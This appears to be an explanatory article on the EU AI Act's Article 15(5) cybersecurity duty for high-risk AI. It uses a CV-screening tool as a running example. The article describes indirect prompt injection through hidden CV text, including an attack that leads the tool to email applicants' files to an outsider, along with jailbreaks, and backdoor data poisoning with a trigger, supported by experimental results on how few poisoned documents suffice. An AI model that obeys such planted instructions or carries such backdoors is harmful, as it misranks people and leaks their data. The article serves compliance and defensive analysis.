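# The cybersecurity duty for high-risk AI systems: protecting their use, outputs and performance from unauthorised alteration

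## What the law requires, of whom and from when

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules are stricter for systems that pose greater risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. Systems that pose an unacceptable risk are banned. High-risk systems are legal but must meet the strictest requirements, which concern risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight and, in Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

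Article 15(5) requires a high-risk AI system to withstand outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change what it does. Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose preamble lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks specific to AI, alongside bias and unpredictable behaviour. Article 15(5) is only three sentences long and contains no test, threshold or named product, so a great deal depends on how a company reads it.

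### Which systems, and whose duty

An AI system can qualify as high-risk by two routes, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the official wording of both. Under the product safety route, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or is itself such a product, and if an outside body must assess that product before sale. The Commission's usual example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The 2026 amendments narrowed what counts as a safety component. A system that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health and safety, according to the amending text reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* page.

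Article 15 does not directly cover products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars, aircraft and (since the 2026 amendments) machinery. Equivalent requirements are to come through each sector's own law, and for machinery the Commission must write them so that they apply by 2 August 2028. Products in Section A, which include medical devices, are covered directly, but the Commission may limit the Act's requirements where the sector's law already protects people equally well.

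A system can also qualify as high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

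A CV-screening tool might use a language model to score each incoming application against the job description, show recruiters a ranked list, and send e-mail to applicants and colleagues. The European Commission's *Employment* page, which collects examples from its draft guidelines, classifies a tool that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk, even if recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. The page lists as exempt a tool that only organises CVs into a searchable database and one that only sends e-mails acknowledging receipt.

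The e-mail function of our tool would probably fall outside the high-risk rules on its own, but it falls within them when combined with the ranking function. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal commentary on the draft guidelines, the Commission intends to assess linked and agentic systems as a whole when their combined purpose is high-risk. The guidelines are not final. The Commission published the drafts on 19 May 2026, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) noted, and took comments on them into July. Including the e-mail function matters for security because the ability to send e-mail is the tool's most dangerous feature.

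The main duty under Article 15(5) falls on the provider. This is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority, and it has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions. If a software company sells the CV tool to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. If the chain's own IT department builds the tool on a bought-in language model and the chain uses it under its own name, the chain is both. Many firms that think of themselves as users of AI could become providers this way.

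### What an attacker might alter

The first sentence of Article 15(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" exploit "system vulnerabilities" to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. The Act defines neither quoted phrase. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

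Article 15(5) covers deliberate attacks, whereas Article 15(4) covers robustness, meaning resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies that nobody intended. Paragraph 4 applies if an applicant uploads a badly scanned CV and the tool misreads it, but paragraph 5 applies if somebody designs a file so that the tool will misread it. The two cases can look identical to the provider, at least at first.

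"System vulnerabilities" covers more than the model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* prints the article beside Recital 76, one of the numbered explanations in the Act's preamble. According to the recital, attackers can target assets that only an AI system has, such as its training data or trained model, or exploit weaknesses in the system's other digital assets and in "the underlying ICT infrastructure", which means the ordinary servers, networks and software it runs on. Providers should take suitable measures against both, taking the infrastructure into account "as appropriate". Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

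The CV tool shows why both belong in the same duty. Suppose a weak candidate appears at the top of the list. The candidate may have added a line to the CV, invisible to a human reader, that instructs the language model to give a high score. The model processes this line together with the career history and may follow it. This is prompt injection, in which instructions make a language model act against its intended use. It is indirect here because the instructions sit inside content that the model reads. An intruder with a recruiter's stolen password could produce the same wrong ranking without manipulating the model, by changing a 41 to a 94 in the database where scores are usually stored. The recruiter sees the same altered output in both cases, but the repairs are entirely different.

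Attackers can degrade performance in the same two ways. If the provider retrains the model every month on recruiters' feedback, someone could attack through the model by submitting enough false feedback to make the scores unreliable. A cruder attacker could flood the upload page with thousands of junk files until the tool takes hours to process a genuine application, or send a malformed document that crashes the software that opens attachments. Any website with an upload button faces these last two problems, and defences against them are much older than language models.

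The third case, in which the attacker alters the tool's use, is the worst, because a system for choosing candidates can be made to leak their data. Hidden text in one application could direct the model to e-mail the other applicants' files to an outside address. The tool already has access to those files and permission to send mail, so the model can follow the attacker's instructions without any malfunction in the software. In the conventional version, an intruder gets into the mail server's settings and adds a rule that copies every outgoing message to their own address. The model then works correctly throughout, so no test of it would reveal the attack.

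A false ranking harms the other candidates and the employer, while the leak harms every applicant on file, including those the tool had scored correctly.

### Which measures, and against which attacks

Under the second sentence of Article 15(5), technical solutions for cybersecurity must be appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks. Providers therefore have some discretion, and a measure that suffices for one system may be inadequate for another. A version of the CV tool that cannot send e-mail presents a smaller risk than one that can, so its provider could reasonably do less about hidden instructions. Recital 74 adds two reference points, the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The security required will therefore change as attacks and defences develop, and under Article 15(1) the system must maintain an appropriate level of security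 throughout its lifecycle.

The third sentence turns to vulnerabilities that exist because the system contains a trained model. For these, the technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures against five listed problems:

- Data poisoning is the manipulation of the data that a model learns from, so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. For the CV tool, this could mean doctored records of past hiring decisions.
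- Model poisoning is the manipulation of a pre-trained component that a developer then builds into the system. A provider that downloads a language model from a public site takes on whatever someone has planted in it.
- Adversarial examples, also known as model evasion, are inputs that an attacker has altered, often slightly, to make the model give a wrong output, such as a CV with a few odd word choices that lift its score although the career it describes is the same.
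- Confidentiality attacks extract training data, model parameters or hidden instructions from a system. Recital 76 mentions one variety, membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.
- Model flaws are weaknesses in the model itself. The Act gives no definition, and this item is unlike the others, since a flaw is something an attacker finds and not something an attacker does.

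The list does not name prompt injection. Prompt injection fits best under adversarial examples, which the Act describes broadly enough to include it, as inputs designed to make the model err. The list elaborates on the first sentence but does not limit it, so a provider still has to deal with attacks that are not listed, such as the stolen password and the altered mail rule.

The measures are to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" the listed attacks. The Act does not define these five verbs either, but together they cover the time before, during and after an attack. In the example of the hidden text in a CV, the provider could prevent the attack by stripping invisible text from every file before the model reads it. It could detect an attack it fails to prevent by flagging candidates whose scores are far out of line with their qualifications. Responding might mean putting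 the application on hold and switching off the tool's outgoing mail during an investigation. Resolving the attack would include fixing the vulnerability and rescoring every candidate whom the false ranking had pushed down. "Control for" is harder to interpret, but it probably comes closest to limiting the harm from attacks that nobody has managed to stop, for example by letting the tool write only to addresses that a recruiter has approved.

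An input filter, however good, addresses only the first of the five verbs, "prevent". A provider that has bought a filter but has no logs, no way to switch a function off and no plan for correcting bad rankings has not done most of what the sentence requires, unless it can explain why the other measures were not appropriate in its case.

### Standards, dates and fines

In EU product law, legislators normally write broad requirements, and the European standards bodies then work out technical specifications that companies can follow. Once the Commission cites such a specification in the Official Journal, it is a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The AI Act's standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked the standards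 bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023, and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest, including the one for cybersecurity, were still in development. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, can also stand in for compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

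Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. Under the original Act, Article 15 would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III and a year later to systems that are high-risk under product safety law. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. The CV tool is in the first group, so its provider has no obligation under Article 15(5) until December 2027, though data protection law already requires the provider to keep applicants' data secure.

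If a provider has lawfully placed a high-risk system on the market, or put it into service, before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. According to the recitals to the European Union's 2026 regulation, this exemption covers the type and model, not each individual copy. If the provider of the CV tool made a single sale in November 2027, it could keep selling the same version to new customers for years without meeting Article 15(5). The only fixed end date is for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. Providers and deployers of those systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event.

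A grace period like this spares companies the cost of rebuilding products that work, which is sensible for most kinds of rule but less so for cybersecurity. A system whose design stays the same becomes less safe as attackers learn new methods, and the exemption gives providers a reason not to change the design. How much this matters will depend on how often providers rebuild their systems. A company that replaces the language model inside its CV tool in 2028 would struggle to argue that the design had not changed significantly, and few providers are likely to keep an old model for long.

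Article 16 obliges providers to ensure that their high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. Under *Article 99*, a provider that fails to do so faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises the lower figure applies instead, and the 2026 amendments extended this to the next size up, the "small mid-caps". A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face a fine of at most €3 million. Member states can also use other measures. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance summary from the German research institute, mentions warnings, suspensions and recalls. A recall could well cost a provider more than the fine if its only product is a CV tool.

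## How the wording has been interpreted

Article 15(5) applies from December 2027 at the earliest, so no authority has enforced it yet, and its undefined terms are still open to argument. Much of that argument starts from work by Henrik Nolte, Miriam Rateike and Michèle Finck, who looked in machine-learning research for a concept matching each term in Article 15 and found none for some of them.

The Commission could settle some of these questions in its guidelines on applying Article 15, which Article 96 of the Act requires it to write. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission announcement, lists guidelines on "the practical application of the high-risk requirements" among its plans for 2026. The drafts of May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) and two companion documents,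 help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. They do not cover compliance and are not binding, as the newsletter datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Court of Justice of the EU has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

### Who is an unauthorised third party?

Article 15(5) of the Act refers to "unauthorised" third parties, while Recital 76 refers to "malicious" ones, and the two terms can cover different people. A security researcher who breaks into the CV tool to warn its provider is unauthorised but means no harm. A recruiter who uses a valid login to sabotage an ex-colleague's application is malicious, but has permission of a sort. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, takes its definition of cybersecurity from the recital,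 including the word "malicious". But only the article is binding, so a provider would struggle to excuse a security flaw by showing that the person who exploited it meant well.

An outside hacker fits both descriptions. A job applicant who hides instructions in a CV is a harder case, because the employer has invited applicants to upload CVs. It makes more sense to attach authorisation to acts than to persons. The applicant may submit a CV for assessment but may not give instructions to the model that assesses it. If authorisation belonged to persons, the applicant would be an authorised party and Article 15(5) would not cover the attack. The draft standard fits the reading based on acts. Its definition of indirect prompt injection depends on whether somebody embeds instructions to influence the system's behaviour "contrary to its intended use", not on whether the attacker had permission to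 submit the document.

"Malicious" fits the applicant less well, because most people who try this presumably want an interview and bear no ill will. The word can only cover them if it means little more than "deliberate", which is roughly how Nolte and colleagues treat it. They contrast deliberate attempts with unintended causes, and their analysis does not involve ill will.

Careers advisers have long told applicants to repeat the words of the job advertisement because screening software looks for them. This is also a deliberate attempt to influence the output, but unlike hidden instructions, the words are visible to recruiters and the system processes them as its provider intended. The distinction between acceptable and unauthorised influence probably depends on whether the text is concealed, or on whether it gives instructions instead of describing a career, but neither the Act nor the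 draft standard specifies this.

It is unclear whether a user with a valid login counts as a third party when they jailbreak the system, that is, talk a language model out of its safety restrictions. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, because resisting them protects the system against misuse. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, also read Article 15 as covering such users, saying it applies to deliberate attempts by "users or third parties" to get round a system's safeguards. But listing users separately suggests that they are not third parties. The draft standard has the same problem. Its definition of cybersecurity covers only third parties, while its definition of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types instructions straight into the system, is plainly meant to include users.

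In ordinary legal usage a third party is somebody outside the relationship, and a recruiter at the supermarket chain that bought the CV tool is not obviously outside it. But the recruiter's login gives permission to rank candidates, not, for example, to extract the tool's hidden instructions. If courts decided that the recruiter was not a third party, the provider would still have to deal with jailbreaks under Article 9, which requires it to assess risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It would also have little practical reason to treat users differently from intruders, because an intruder with a stolen password can type the same words as the recruiter and the software cannot distinguish between them.

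Suppliers are easier to classify. The Act uses "operator" as a collective term for the firms it regulates along the chain: providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A company that only supplies a pre-trained model for somebody else's system is not on that list, which supports treating it as a third party. If it plants a backdoor, it exceeds any permission it had. Perhaps more often, an outsider corrupts the supplier's model before the provider downloads it. Article 15(5) must cover this case, or its mention of model poisoning would have little point. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the Act into a checklist for recruitment tools, accordingly asks providers how they verify the integrity of third-party components and what contractual safeguards they have. If a supplier's routine model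 update makes the rankings worse, the change is harder to call unauthorised, because the provider agreed to updates.

The provider's own employees are the most doubtful case. An engineer who quietly edits the scoring instructions has the access rights to do so, and it sounds odd to call an employee a third party. The problem does arise in practice. xAI, for example, blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions of its chatbot Grok for the chatbot's behaviour in May 2025. EU data protection law offers a partial model. Article 4(10) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) excludes from "third party" people who handle data under a company's direct authority and with its permission, so an employee who goes beyond that permission becomes a third party. The definition can't simply be copied, however, because it also excludes the person whose data it is, which would exempt our job applicant.

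Still, its treatment of staff seems right for Article 15(5). Read this way, a third party is anyone who alters the system without permission, whatever login they hold. The objection is that EU drafters can mention insiders explicitly when they want to. For example, Gardhouse and colleagues report that the code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose AI models lists protections against insider misuse among the expected security measures. A provider that wants to be safe will guard against its own staff, but an authority that tried to fine it for failing to do so would face a serious argument about the wording.

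### What counts as a vulnerability?

The Act does not define "vulnerability", so Nolte and colleagues use a working definition from CVE, the American catalogue of known security weaknesses. CVE defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker could use it to read secret information, alter correct information, or stop a system from working.

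This definition is wider than the first sentence of Article 15(5), which covers attempts to *alter* a system's use, outputs or performance. Someone who extracts past applicants' records from the model may alter nothing, but the third sentence lists confidentiality attacks. Either extracting confidential data counts as altering the system's use, or the list covers more than the sentence it elaborates on. The draft standard avoids the problem by including attempts to compromise the system's "security properties" in its definition of cybersecurity.

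Article 15(5) also distinguishes system vulnerabilities from "AI specific" ones. Nolte and colleagues treat AI-specific vulnerabilities as a subset of system vulnerabilities and propose a thought experiment for identifying them. A vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model is replaced with a component that is not AI. They read the Act as defining AI by its ability to infer how to get from input to output, so the replacement has to be something like a rule-based program whose rules people wrote by hand. A program that learned its rules from data would not qualify, because it is still an AI model.

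Suppose we replace the CV tool's language model with a program that gives ten points for a relevant degree and two for each year of experience.

An intruder with a stolen password can still log in and change the stored scores. The weakness survives the replacement, so it is conventional.

A hidden line ordering the model to award full marks has no effect on the points program, which does not follow instructions in the text, so prompt injection is AI-specific. But this result depends on how we describe the weakness. If the applicant hides twenty extra qualifications in white text, the points program may well count them. The weakness is then that the tool reads text the recruiter cannot see, and it remains if the points program replaces the model. Invisible text can therefore exploit either an AI-specific vulnerability or a conventional one, depending on what it says.

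In the third case, the provider downloads a model file from a public site, and ordinary malicious code in the file runs when the provider's software opens it. This weakness seems conventional, because the attack has nothing to do with anything the model learned. But removing the model also removes the file, so the weakness seems to count as AI-specific under the test. The test works better if everything else is held constant. If the provider had downloaded the points program from the same site and opened it just as carelessly, the same code could have run. With that refinement, the weakness counts as conventional, and the test gives sensible results in all three cases.

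The classification matters because the five verbs in the third sentence, from "prevent" to "control for", apply only to AI-specific vulnerabilities. The draft standard also covers only these and leaves conventional security to other standards. A provider that misclassifies a weakness may therefore fail to address it under either set of standards. However, the classification is a poor guide to choosing a fix. Prompt injection is AI-specific, but the list of approved addresses that would stop the CV tool from leaking files is a conventional email security measure that long predates language models.

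#### The trouble with "model flaws"

According to Nolte and colleagues, the last item in the list, "model flaws", has no established counterpart in machine-learning research. In software, a flaw usually means a bug, which is a coding mistake. The other items in the list are not coding mistakes. Adversarial examples, for instance, work on correctly built and trained models because they exploit how such models normally behave. So it is unclear whether "model flaws" covers only coding errors or also other ways of exploiting a model. Nolte and colleagues suggest that it means flaws that enable the exploitation of AI-specific vulnerabilities.

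This suggestion usefully ties the phrase to security, but it is close to circular. A vulnerability is already an exploitable weakness, so describing a flaw as something that makes a weakness exploitable adds little.

More recent work has mostly avoided the question by treating model flaws as a kind of attack. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which extracts a list of risks from Articles 9 to 15, lists "exploitation of model flaws" separately from model poisoning. The draft standard uses almost the same phrase in its list of threats. It also has a separate clause on model flaws, with measures under each of the five verbs, next to the clauses on poisoning, evasion and confidentiality.

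A separate clause for "model flaws" makes sense only if some attacks fit nowhere else, and such attacks exist. For example, someone could send the CV tool a document that makes the language model produce an enormously long answer, tying up the servers for hours. This corrupts no training data and extracts no secrets, and the eventual score may be correct. Treating "model flaws" as a residual category for cases like this gives the term a distinct meaning and keeps it within the subject of the paragraph. A model that undervalues foreign degrees has a flaw in the everyday sense, but if no attacker exploits it, the flaw is a problem of accuracy or bias and belongs under other provisions.

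Gardhouse and colleagues, who study AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision), criticise the list as a whole. They consider it a bad fit for agents because it focuses on tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points, whereas an attacker might steer an agent through a series of steps that each look harmless. This describes the list fairly but is a weaker objection to the article, because the article's first sentence covers any attempt to alter a system's "use" and the list is not exhaustive. Providers of agents still lack detail on how to deal with such attacks.

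### Where does cybersecurity end and robustness begin?

Article 15 separates accidents from attacks, but machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. The term covers a model's ability to cope with unfamiliar or noisy data and its ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it, which they call adversarial robustness. Nolte and colleagues therefore propose reading the Act's "robustness" as non-adversarial robustness and its "cybersecurity" as adversarial robustness.

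The drafting history supports treating resistance to attack as part of cybersecurity rather than robustness. The ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019 included it in "technical robustness and safety" and did not mention cybersecurity. A 2020 Commission white paper still listed attacks under robustness and accuracy. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act was the first official document to place them under cybersecurity. Recital 27, which still describes resistance to tampering as technical robustness, appears to be left over from the earlier approach.

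Other authors have not adopted the division. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a framework for checking compliance, puts adversarial attacks under robustness, together with drifting data and broken components. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) cites an international quality standard for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, which lists adversarial data as a robustness threat alongside unseen, biased and invalid data. A provider that follows such sources might have good tests against manipulated CVs but record them in the wrong chapter of its documentation, which is a minor fault as long as the tests exist.

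The more serious conflict is with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, which sets up a system for certifying the security of digital products and services. It defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and other people from cyber threats. A cyber threat can be any event or action that could do damage, whether an accident or an attack. Nolte and colleagues object that the AI Act artificially splits this concept in two. They add that the mismatch matters because Article 42(2) of the AI Act presumes that a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. That would suggest that the broader definition applies.

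The conflict is real but probably less troublesome than it sounds. As Nolte and colleagues note, the presumption only holds as far as the certificate covers the requirements of Article 15. A certificate that covers both accidents and attacks covers attacks, so the broader definition does not harm the provider. The danger is that a certifier might test a company's servers thoroughly against fire, power cuts and intruders but never examine whether anybody could poison its training data. The certificate would then fail to cover half of Article 15(5), despite resting on a broad definition of cybersecurity.

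The draft standard limits cybersecurity to resilience against malicious third parties, but it defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, without mentioning intent. This may be an oversight, but it suits the people who run these systems. If the CV tool's scores begin to drift, the cause could be a saboteur submitting false feedback or a careless recruiter who clicks "good match" on everything, and the provider needs an alert in either case. The distinction between deliberate and accidental causes is useful afterwards, when a lawyer has to decide which paragraph the provider breached.

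### How strict is the duty?

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, while Article 15(5) requires them to be "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer from this difference that the cybersecurity duty is slightly less strict. They suggest that a higher duty of care is justified for errors and faults because these are mainly within the provider's control, whereas the provider has less control over what attackers do.

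This reading has some merit. The two phrases appear in neighbouring paragraphs, and lawyers normally assume that different words mean different things. Also, no provider can promise complete protection, which Nolte and colleagues attribute to the fact that nobody can foresee every kind of attack and that attackers adapt to whatever defences they meet.

But the argument is weak, partly because "as possible" can weaken a duty as easily as strengthen it. If a system is so fragile that nobody could make it withstand a certain problem, it might still be as resilient as possible, but it would not be resilient. On the wording alone, Article 15(5) could just as well be the stricter of the two.

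The reasoning about control is also weak. Article 15(4) includes errors that arise in the system's environment and from its interaction with people, and the provider of a CV tool has no more control over how job-seekers format their documents than over whether they cheat. In both cases, the provider does control the weakness in its own system. It cannot stop people from hiding instructions in CVs, but it decides whether the model that reads them can send e-mail. There is even a case for a stricter duty against attacks, because random faults can occur anywhere, while attackers look for the failure that does the most damage and repeat an attack that works.

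Most importantly, the two paragraphs lead to the same test. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of both robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 8 ties both to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Under Article 9, the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system overall, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", as quoted in *Position* (2025). Article 9(5) also requires providers to eliminate or reduce identified risks as far as is technically feasible through design and development. This closely resembles "as resilient as possible", and it applies to attacks that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights just as it applies to faults. It is therefore hard to construct a case in which a provider could lawfully omit a measure against attackers that it would have to take against accidents.

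Nolte and colleagues themselves show the risk of relying on fine differences in the English text. The Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and an "appropriate" one for high-risk systems, but the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use a single word for both.

Under Article 9(4), the provider has to weigh security against the Act's other requirements and record any trade-offs in its technical documentation, so the duty is not absolute. If the CV tool rejected every file with unusual formatting, it would stop many hidden instructions but also reject honest applicants who had used an elaborate template. The provider may accept some risk to avoid rejecting those applicants, but not just to save itself extra work. The draft standard also allows for the fact that nobody can remove every risk, and it permits alternative measures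 that the provider can justify.

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and adds that systems must perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle. The Act defines neither word. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure stability over time by the variance of a metric, so that low variance could count as consistency. Low variance alone is a poor measure of security. A filter that stops 60% of crafted CVs every month is consistent, but it also misses 40% every month. Another filter might stop 95% for eleven months and then only 40% in the twelfth, when a new trick spreads. Its yearly average is still about 90%, but that doesn't help an applicant displaced by a cheat in the twelfth month. Presumably the Act requires the level to be appropriate and to remain so, in which case the provider has to look at the worst month as well as the average.

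This is not simple to measure for a tool whose outputs have no right answer. Gardhouse and colleagues make the point about accuracy, using the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where no single decision is indisputably correct. The same is true of ranking job candidates. Resistance to attack is easier to measure in one respect, because the provider can score the same CV with and without the hidden line. If the score changes, the attack has altered the output, whatever the correct score might have been.

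### The whole system or its parts?

Researchers mostly test models, but the Act regulates systems, which also include databases, user interfaces, network connections and the software that prepares inputs and processes outputs. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results to judge the whole system. They rely on the third sentence of Article 15(5), which names training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model as separate targets of attack.

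The conclusion goes a little further than the text, which lists things that attackers target but does not quite require providers to assess each one individually. The list also applies only "where appropriate". Assessing each item is still a sensible working method, because the provider of the CV tool could hardly know whether the system is secure without looking at the training data, the e-mail function and the login page in turn.

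Combining the test results is the difficult part. Suppose the tool has two filters against hidden instructions and each misses 10% of them in separate tests. If the misses are independent, only 10 out of 1,000 attacks (1%) get past both. But if both filters miss the same attacks, 100 get through. The separate tests give the same results in both cases. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that such interdependencies are a challenge. A component can also pass every test and still contribute to a vulnerability, as when an e-mail function reliably sends whatever message the model passes to it.

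So the provider has to test the assembled system as well. The first sentence of Article 15(5) supports this, because it requires the "high-risk AI system", rather than any part of it, to be resilient. The Commission's plan to classify linked systems as a whole also supports this. Mondaq explains that one aim of the plan is to stop providers from splitting up a system to escape the rules. The plan concerns only classification, but it would be strange to count the e-mail function as part of a high-risk system and then not test the combination.

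### Are organisational measures required?

Article 15(5) mentions only "technical solutions", whereas Article 15(4) calls for "technical and organisational measures" to make systems robust. Organisational measures include staff training, rules on who may approve a change to the model, and an on-call rota for incidents. Other EU rules on security, such as Article 32 of the GDPR and Article 21 of the NIS 2 Directive (which covers organisations in important sectors), require both kinds. Elisabetta Biasin, Burcu Yasar and Erik Kamenjasevic criticised the omission in a 2023 article on the cybersecurity of medical devices, while the Act was still going through the legislature.

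Nolte and colleagues leave open whether cybersecurity implicitly includes organisational measures. They consider the gap less serious because Article 26(1) requires *deployers* to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues, writing a year later, draw the same contrast between deployers and providers.

The deployer's duty covers only part of the gap. A supermarket chain can train its recruiters and decide who gets a login, but it cannot decide which of the software company's engineers may edit the training data, or make that company check a new language model before installing it. And since the chain only has to follow the provider's instructions for use, the quality of its organisational measures will depend on the quality of those instructions.

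The better argument is that Article 15(5) often cannot work without organisational measures on the provider's side. Two of its five verbs are "respond" and "resolve", and although software can raise an alarm, somebody has to read it and decide what to do. The standard-writers seem to agree in part, since the scope of the draft standard covers "organizational and technical solutions" and its definition of a control includes organisational ones. However, its list of organisational controls is in an annex marked "informative", which means it is advice, not a requirement. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* is less cautious, and its questions on Article 15(5) cover whether the provider has a cybersecurity strategy and periodically reassesses the risks, for example after retraining.

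Article 15(5) can still be read strictly, as not requiring organisational measures. Legislators included the word "organisational" in paragraph 4 but not in paragraph 5, and the omission may have been deliberate. A company facing a fine could reasonably argue that the Act did not require the procedure it lacked. An authority would have a stronger case if it showed that the system was not resilient because nobody had been responsible for monitoring it. It could also rely on Article 17, which requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system with written policies and procedures. A provider without any organisational measures would be in breach of that article, however a court interpreted the omission in Article 15(5).

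## Experiments on corrupted training data and pre-trained models

Data poisoning and model poisoning are the first two attacks listed in Article 15(5), and both corrupt a model while it is being built. How much effort a provider should put into defending against them depends on how little tampering an attack needs and whether the provider's own later training would remove its effects. Researchers have measured both factors in the laboratory, and most of the results are unfavourable to providers.

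Language models usually go through two broad stages of training. In pre-training, a developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, mostly from the public web, and the model learns to predict the next word. In fine-tuning, the same developer or another company trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as CVs with the scores that recruiters gave them. An attacker can tamper with the data used in either stage. The provider of our CV tool probably controls only the fine-tuning data, because it bought or downloaded a model that somebody else had pre-trained. Many systems also look up documents while they run, and a false document can mislead the model without altering the model itself.

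### How a few examples change a model

A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts them in small steps. For each example, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer. The training software computes the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer marked as correct. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The updated parameters are θ′ = θ − ηG, where θ is the current parameters, G is the gradient and η sets the size of the step.

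This procedure treats genuine and planted examples alike. Suppose an attacker adds some weak CVs to the CV tool's training data, all mentioning the same fictitious award and labelled "strong candidate". At first the model might give that label a probability of 1%, so the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. For a genuine example whose correct label already gets a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1. Training pushes up the model's internal score for the labelled answer in proportion to one minus its probability, so the planted example pushes about ten times as hard (0.99 against 0.10). This push weakens as the model learns to associate the award with the label.

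The planted CVs contradict the genuine ones, which teach the model to score weak candidates low. The model can fit both by learning an exception, so that weak candidates score low unless the award appears. This exception is a backdoor, and the award is its trigger. Genuine CVs never mention the award, so training on them does little to remove the exception. Ordinary tests rarely reveal the backdoor either, because a test set of genuine CVs doesn't contain the trigger and the provider doesn't know what to add.

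### A fixed number or a fixed share?

Earlier research on pre-training usually assumed that an attacker controlled a certain percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or part of one). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some runs with different amounts of clean data.

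A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

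The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totalled 420,000. The table compares these 250 documents with the number of that length an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the training data, the share used in an earlier study.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
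| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

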